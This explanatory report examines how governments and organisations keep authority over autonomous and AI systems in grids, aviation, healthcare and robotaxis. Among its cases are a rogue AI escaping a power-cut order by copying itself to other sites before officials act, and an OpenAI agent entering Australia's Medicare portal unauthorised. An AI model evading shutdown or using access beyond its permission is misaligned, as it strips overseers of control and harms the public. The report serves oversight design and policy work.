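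The paper identifies five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. Officials may not be able to find the building, because a model takes far less computing power to run than to train and could therefore be running at many more sites. Backup generators may keep the computers going. The law and the institutions that would have to apply it add uncertainty. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the system might copy itself elsewhere first.

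pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports that a transmission line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, prompted data centres to switch to emergency generators in July 2026. More than 3 gigawatts of demand left the grid almost at once. The generators are there to keep the computers running when grid power fails, but losing so much demand at once can raise the grid's voltage.

The delays add up:

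time to stop the system = time to find it + time to get a lawful order + time to carry it out + time the backup power lasts

Suppose it takes one day to find the building, five to get a court order and half a day to disconnect it, and the generators have fuel for two days. The system would keep running for eight and a half days. An emergency law that let an official sign the order within an hour would cut the total to about three and a half days. If the order also covered the generators, the total would fall to about a day and a half. This invented example illustrates the paper's criticism that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

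One objection is that the government seldom needs to interfere with the power supply, because it can act through the developer. DeBardeleben describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. The order took effect because Anthropic controlled the models and complied, which the Brown scenario rules out. The case still shows that the earlier steps can work, and that keeping developers able to shut down their models may be more valuable than new legal authority over utilities.

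Another response is to build better kill switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are trying layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the computers they need. An article published by the office of US Representative Ted Lieu calls for a kill switch. But large systems run across many machines, so unplugging one would not stop them, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

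Colgan and colleagues concede that if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work, however good the law is. Their diagnosis, which offers no proposals, is therefore most useful for systems that are dangerous but slow to move.

### The five powers of a government

**Setting goals and limits** is the power governments exercise most easily, as long as the system needs their permission. Britain can refuse a robotaxi company a licence, and Utah could attach conditions when it waived its prescribing rules for Doctronic. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, by contrast had no such permission to withhold. Limits on a system that can reach any website have to apply to the company that develops or tests it, which may be in another country.

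Governments know much less than the companies they regulate. OpenAI told the committee in Sydney that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more, and its own AI models do much of the searching. Few regulators could repeat that search. A regulator could still require companies to keep such records and have independent experts check a sample, which would give some evidence of what the company's search missed.

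Intervention works best when officials can quickly reach someone who already controls the machines. California's emergency officials, for example, can order a robotaxi operator to move its whole fleet out of an area. A government could require data centres, as a condition of connecting to the grid, to name a person who can be reached at any hour and can shut down particular equipment together with its backup supply. Regular drills would show how long this takes. These measures would not help against an agent running in an unknown building, but they would reduce the delay in cases where a shutdown could work.

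Whether a government can do without an autonomous system depends on what the public can tolerate. A minister may have the legal power to suspend the licence of a company whose cars carry half a city's commuters, but decide against it because there aren't enough buses. The legal power stays the same over the years, but using it becomes far more disruptive as people come to depend on the service. Regulators can slow this loss of practical control by requiring a working alternative before a service grows, when one often still exists.

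An organisation has to be accountable, because the system has no job or reputation to lose. DeBardeleben argues that liability influences an AI system's actions only if the organisation turns it into controls beforehand. Under the AI Act, a company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is a much stronger incentive than the penalty NATS expected, but it applies to infrastructure only from December 2027. In Australia, after the October hearing, officials were still working out whether anyone had broken a law.

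## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A system can give authority to one group while taking it from another, so the table shows whose power changed in each case. "Operator" means the person who does or supervises the work, such as a pilot or a doctor. "Organisation" means the company or service that runs it, and "public" includes the government. Each mark is a judgement about whether the group had more or less of a power than it would have had without the system. A dash means the system made little difference.

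| Case | Set goals and limits | Know what is happening | Intervene in time | Take over or do without | Hold to account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic equipment in the Spanish blackout | Weakened: public | Weakened: operator | Weakened: operator | Unclear: organisation | Unclear: public |
| AI advisers in control rooms | Unclear: organisation | Unclear: operator | Strengthened: operator, given enough warning | Unclear: operator | Unclear: organisation |
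| AI in Swedish breast screening | Strengthened: organisation | Unclear: organisation | Strengthened: organisation | Unclear: organisation | Unclear: public |
| AI in colonoscopy | – | Strengthened: less experienced operators | – | Unclear: operator | – |
| Prescription renewal in Utah | Strengthened: public. Weakened: operator | Unclear: public | Weakened: operator, from phase two | – | Unclear: public |
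| The original MCAS | Weakened: public | Weakened: operator | Weakened: operator | – | Unclear: public |
| TCAS and Auto GCAS | – | Strengthened: pilots. Weakened: controllers | Strengthened: pilots | – | – |
| British flight-plan software | Unclear: public | Weakened: organisation | – | Weakened: organisation | Unclear: public |
| Robotaxis in San Francisco | Weakened: public | Weakened: public | Weakened: operator | Weakened: organisation | Unclear: public |
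| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | Weakened: public | Weakened: public | Weakened: public | – | Unclear: public |

In every case except Utah where people lost the power to intervene, somebody also did not know what the machine was doing. Spain's operators couldn't see rooftop panels switching off, and most MAX pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. A single score for authority could hide this connection. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* proposes a Human Authority Index that covers decision clarity, cognitive sustainability and psychosocial safety. If an index let a good rating for one power offset a bad rating for another, it might give a fairly high score to a pilot who could switch a system off but didn't know when to do so.

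No case shows a clear gain in accountability. Who answers for a failure depends on records, contracts and inquiries, which people have to set up separately. The table also can't show how often autonomy weakens authority, because investigators write long reports about failures but rarely document normal operation.

### What the design has to provide

The machine's speed should suit the task. Schulman (2015), in *Transitioning to Autonomy*, says that a machine must sometimes act fast to reach safety because human judgement is too slow, and should sometimes slow down so that people can judge. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly suggests reducing the speed or scope of a machine's decisions to what people can supervise. Slowing a protection relay would be dangerous, but an AI-guided electricity trading company could probably wait a few minutes between large changes.

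Schulman, a political scientist, watched operators struggle with new software at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. The software, introduced in 2004 partly to reduce the need for dispatchers' judgement, worked out the cheapest instructions for power stations every five minutes. The first errors were obvious, such as an instruction for 5 million megawatts, about a hundred times the state's record demand. Later errors were harder to detect, and operators could no longer follow the logic of some instructions. They responded by entering biased demand forecasts to push the software towards the result they wanted.

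The workaround restored some of the operators' effective authority, but it put deliberately wrong figures into the system. A setting that made the software keep more generation in reserve could have had the same effect openly. The operator's next system, which automated a day-ahead market, left even less room for error. One employee complained that it used every spare megawatt, so staff couldn't respond to a problem without cutting into the reserves. Managers had also introduced the system all at once, which made it harder to withdraw a part that worked badly. Schulman's evidence consists of observations and comments, with no count of errors before and after.

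People should also set limits that the machine can't change. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that oversight under the EU's AI Act can include built-in constraints that a system can't override. A limit is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the software it restrains. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies from seven countries recommend this kind of independent limit in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The agencies prefer to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An AI that has no connection into the network can't open a circuit breaker, even if its software malfunctions.

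The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment, partly because they can invent plausible answers. But fixed limits can also be wrong. Relays in Spain operated exactly as set, and some of their thresholds helped to spread the blackout. The people responsible must therefore be able to find and correct a bad limit, which the machine can't do.

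The next two conditions are that people can see the system's state and that they can override it. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, similarly requires a system to show a controller its state well enough to be controlled, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The original MCAS met the second requirement better than the first for pilots, while most rooftop panels in Spain met neither for grid operators.

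The ISO/IEC specification allows the controller to be another machine. A system could therefore meet both requirements and still leave people with no authority, if only another program could control it. ISO/IEC accordingly calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Oversight by a person also has to satisfy:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the machine to obey < time until harm

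An emergency button shortens only the last delay on the left. Gunhild Sætren, a Norwegian safety researcher quoted in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, says that control is "not just a symbolic emergency button". Control also requires authority, time and awareness of the situation.

When two authorities can give opposite orders, everyone must know beforehand which one to follow. Pilots, for example, must obey TCAS when it contradicts a controller. People also need to know which of them takes precedence. NATS found that nobody had been responsible for overseeing its whole response to the flight-plan failure.

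The last design condition is a safe state that doesn't do harm. ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and counts an uncertain state as unsafe. It defines stability separately, as staying the same for a period. A robotaxi stalled in front of a fire engine is stable but not safe. Taken literally, the definition of a safe state is too strict for most infrastructure, since stopping almost always has some unwanted consequence. NATS's software protected aircraft by stopping, but this stranded hundreds of thousands of people. Designers can more realistically choose the state that does the least harm to everyone affected, including people outside the organisation.

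### What the organisation has to provide

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work and rarely had accidents. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* describes the first three: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. These *high-reliability organisations* trained continuously and had people check one another's work. On the carriers, a second crew member watched what the first one did. Senior people normally made the decisions, but in an emergency whoever had the most expertise made them. Schulman and Roe's *High Reliability Management* later applied the approach to California's grid.

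Checking and training require people, so an organisation must staff for its worst hour rather than its average one. It can't always employ enough people to do everything by hand, as NATS's estimate for extra typists showed. It can instead plan a reduced level of operation, employ enough people to run it, and cut demand to match before a backlog forms.

The nine agencies share Bainbridge's worry about lost manual skills. They recommend teaching people to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or a machine's vibration. They also want operators to set thresholds at which a service switches from AI back to ordinary automation or manual work.

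Ordinary automation will often be a better fallback than manual control. Nobody can balance a grid by hand, but a grid company can keep the rule-based controller that its AI replaced. The company then has to switch to the old controller regularly, under realistic load, because engineers may neglect equipment that never runs.

Someone must also be free to switch the AI off. CISA and its partners advise companies to give their own operators control over disabling AI features, and to specify when they may do it. The right on paper may not be enough if the employer punishes needless stops. A service should stop a machine when:

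probability of danger > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + harm that a justified stop prevents)

Suppose a needless stop costs £10,000 and a justified one prevents £990,000 of harm. The service should stop the machine whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. But the operator will get a reprimand for a needless stop. If she fails to stop a dangerous machine, she'll share the blame with its designers, which she considers four times as bad as the reprimand. Her own threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Between 1% and 20%, she has a personal reason to leave the machine running when her employer would want it stopped.

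Incident reporting works best under the same protection, since people who expect punishment will report less. Investigating the reports also requires good records. The agencies recommend logging an AI's actions under an identity distinct from any human or ordinary machine account, so investigators can tell whether a person or the AI changed a setting.

The power to change supplier is the hardest of these conditions to keep. The agencies suggest contracts that require a supplier to explain its AI features, disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and say whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. A customer can enforce these terms more easily if it can change supplier, but replacing a system can take many years, as NATS has found.

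A new supplier may also depend on the same AI model as the old one. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared models and services can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. When the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone, a utility that relied on one of them would have needed a replacement immediately. The agencies' advice is voluntary, so a regulator that wants companies to have an alternative must require one separately.

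### Whether high-reliability practices prevent harm

Roberts acknowledges that most researchers in the field choose organisations they already think are, or should be, reliable. Studying only successful organisations can't show whether failed ones trained and cross-checked just as much. The early studies were also intensive case studies of parts of organisations. A carrier's flight deck, for example, might perform well while another part of the navy created the next problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If he was right, good organisation can reduce accidents but not eliminate them.

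Hospitals have since adopted high-reliability methods, which allows some comparison. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies. In one, 32 American children's hospitals reduced serious safety events from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient days over three years. The study followed the same hospitals over time, so other improvements may explain some of the fall. Another study compared 18 veterans' health facilities that adopted the methods with 121 that hadn't. The adopters reported more events, but the rate of serious ones didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

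The reviewed studies support incident reporting more strongly than they support the whole set of practices. At one veterans' hospital, reports of non-serious events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients after training. Reports of potentially serious events fell from 104 to 42, while serious events didn't change. A rise in minor reports can be good news, because staff may be reporting problems they used to keep quiet about.

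*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) found no significant link between children's healthcare organisations' overall high-reliability scores and serious harm. Organisations with a better safety culture did have less harm, which supports letting staff report problems and stop work without fear. The study can't establish cause and effect, and its results include only 25 of the 95 organisations invited. None of this research tested autonomous systems, so it is indirect evidence for the conditions above.

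### Where the conditions conflict

The nine agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. But each approval takes time, and delays grow long before the staff reach their limit. If requests arrive at random and the time needed to check them varies widely, then for one operator:

average wait = average checking time × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

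Suppose the operator takes five minutes on average to check a request, so she can handle at most 12 an hour. With six requests an hour, she is busy half the time and each request waits five minutes on average. With nine an hour, the average wait is 15 minutes. With 11, it is 55 minutes, although she still seems to have time to spare. A manager who adds a few approvals to make a system safer may instead delay every decision, or push her into approving requests without checking them.

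People can oversee a system without approving each action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. Approvals are most useful for rare, irreversible decisions. Systemic oversight is usually better for frequent small decisions, if early mistakes do little harm.

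Practising without the system also has drawbacks. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found about 637 cancers per 100,000 women, against 496 with standard double reading. If a programme turned the AI off for one examination in twenty, it would find about seven fewer cancers per 100,000 women, although some of those cancers might never have done harm. Testing readers on old mammograms avoids this loss. Grid operators can practise on quiet days at little risk, but they then get no practice in busy conditions, when they would most need the skill. A simulator can provide some of that practice.

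Clear precedence can conflict with letting the best-informed person decide. If a junior engineer understands a fault better than the shift supervisor, the high-reliability approach lets the engineer decide, while a strict chain of command puts the supervisor in charge. An organisation can reduce the conflict by agreeing in advance who takes over in each kind of emergency, but people will still argue over who decides when a surprise fits none of the categories.

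### Why the sectors differ

| Service | Time before harm | Is stopping safe? | Who bears the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity grid | Milliseconds to minutes | No, because customers lose power | Everyone connected |
| Breast screening | Months to years | Usually, if readers can take over soon | Patients |
| Prescription renewal | Hours to months | It depends on the medicine | Patients |
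| Aircraft in flight | Seconds to minutes | No, someone or something must keep flying | Crew, passengers and people nearby |
| Flight-plan processing | Hours | Yes for aircraft already flying, but costly | Passengers and airlines |
| Robotaxis | Seconds for a crash, minutes for a blocked street | It depends where the car stops | Passengers, other road users and people waiting for emergency services |

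How much time there is before harm occurs determines when people can use their judgement. Grid engineers and aircraft designers have to do most of their thinking beforehand, when they choose settings and rehearse failures. A radiologist can examine each case before deciding. But even when people have time to decide, they may be slow to learn of their mistakes, as in breast screening.

Schulman thinks automation is most likely to improve reliability when a process has few variables, little variation and fast feedback. Automation is riskier when a process has many variables, varies widely and requires experience. Pulling an F-16 out of a dive is the first kind of task, and running California's electricity market is the second. This distinction explains the cases better than dividing them into energy, health and transport, since every sector contains both kinds of task.

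An off switch is most valuable where stopping is safe. A clinic that turns off its AI can send out results a week late if it still has enough readers. An airliner has to keep flying, so turning off its automation helps only if the pilots can fly the plane without it. Operators therefore need more practice and a stronger fallback when a service can't stop, even if it uses the same software as one that can.

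A pilot usually shares the danger with the passengers and so has a strong reason to practise and to object to bad design. The crews of the two crashed MAX airliners had that reason but lacked the information to act on it. Someone who supervises robotaxis from an office is in no danger from them, and a company may pay little for the harm it causes outsiders, as NATS expected to. ENTSO-E found that conventional generators in Spain faced no economic consequence for missing their reactive power targets. Where the people in control don't bear the harm, a regulator has to penalise carelessness.

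### A case the list handles badly

The twelve conditions are written for an organisation that has chosen to use a machine and can set terms for it. Most of them are no use to Services Australia, which did not choose to have an OpenAI agent enter its Medicare portal. It couldn't set the agent's speed or limits, see what the agent was doing or switch it off. It had no contract with OpenAI for this system, so it had no supplier to change.

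The list works better for the OpenAI case, but none of its twelve conditions requires anyone to watch the system. ISO/IEC defines an out-of-control state as an unsafe one in which a system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. Nothing OpenAI has disclosed suggests that its agent was in that state. The company could presumably have stopped the agent if it had noticed the breach at the time. A system can be technically controllable and keep good logs while nobody uses the controls or reads the logs.

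Better monitoring at one company wouldn't protect a government from other developers, and a duty to report incidents would help only after a breach. The portal's most immediate protection is ordinary computer security, meaning strict access rules and alarms for unusual requests from people or machines.
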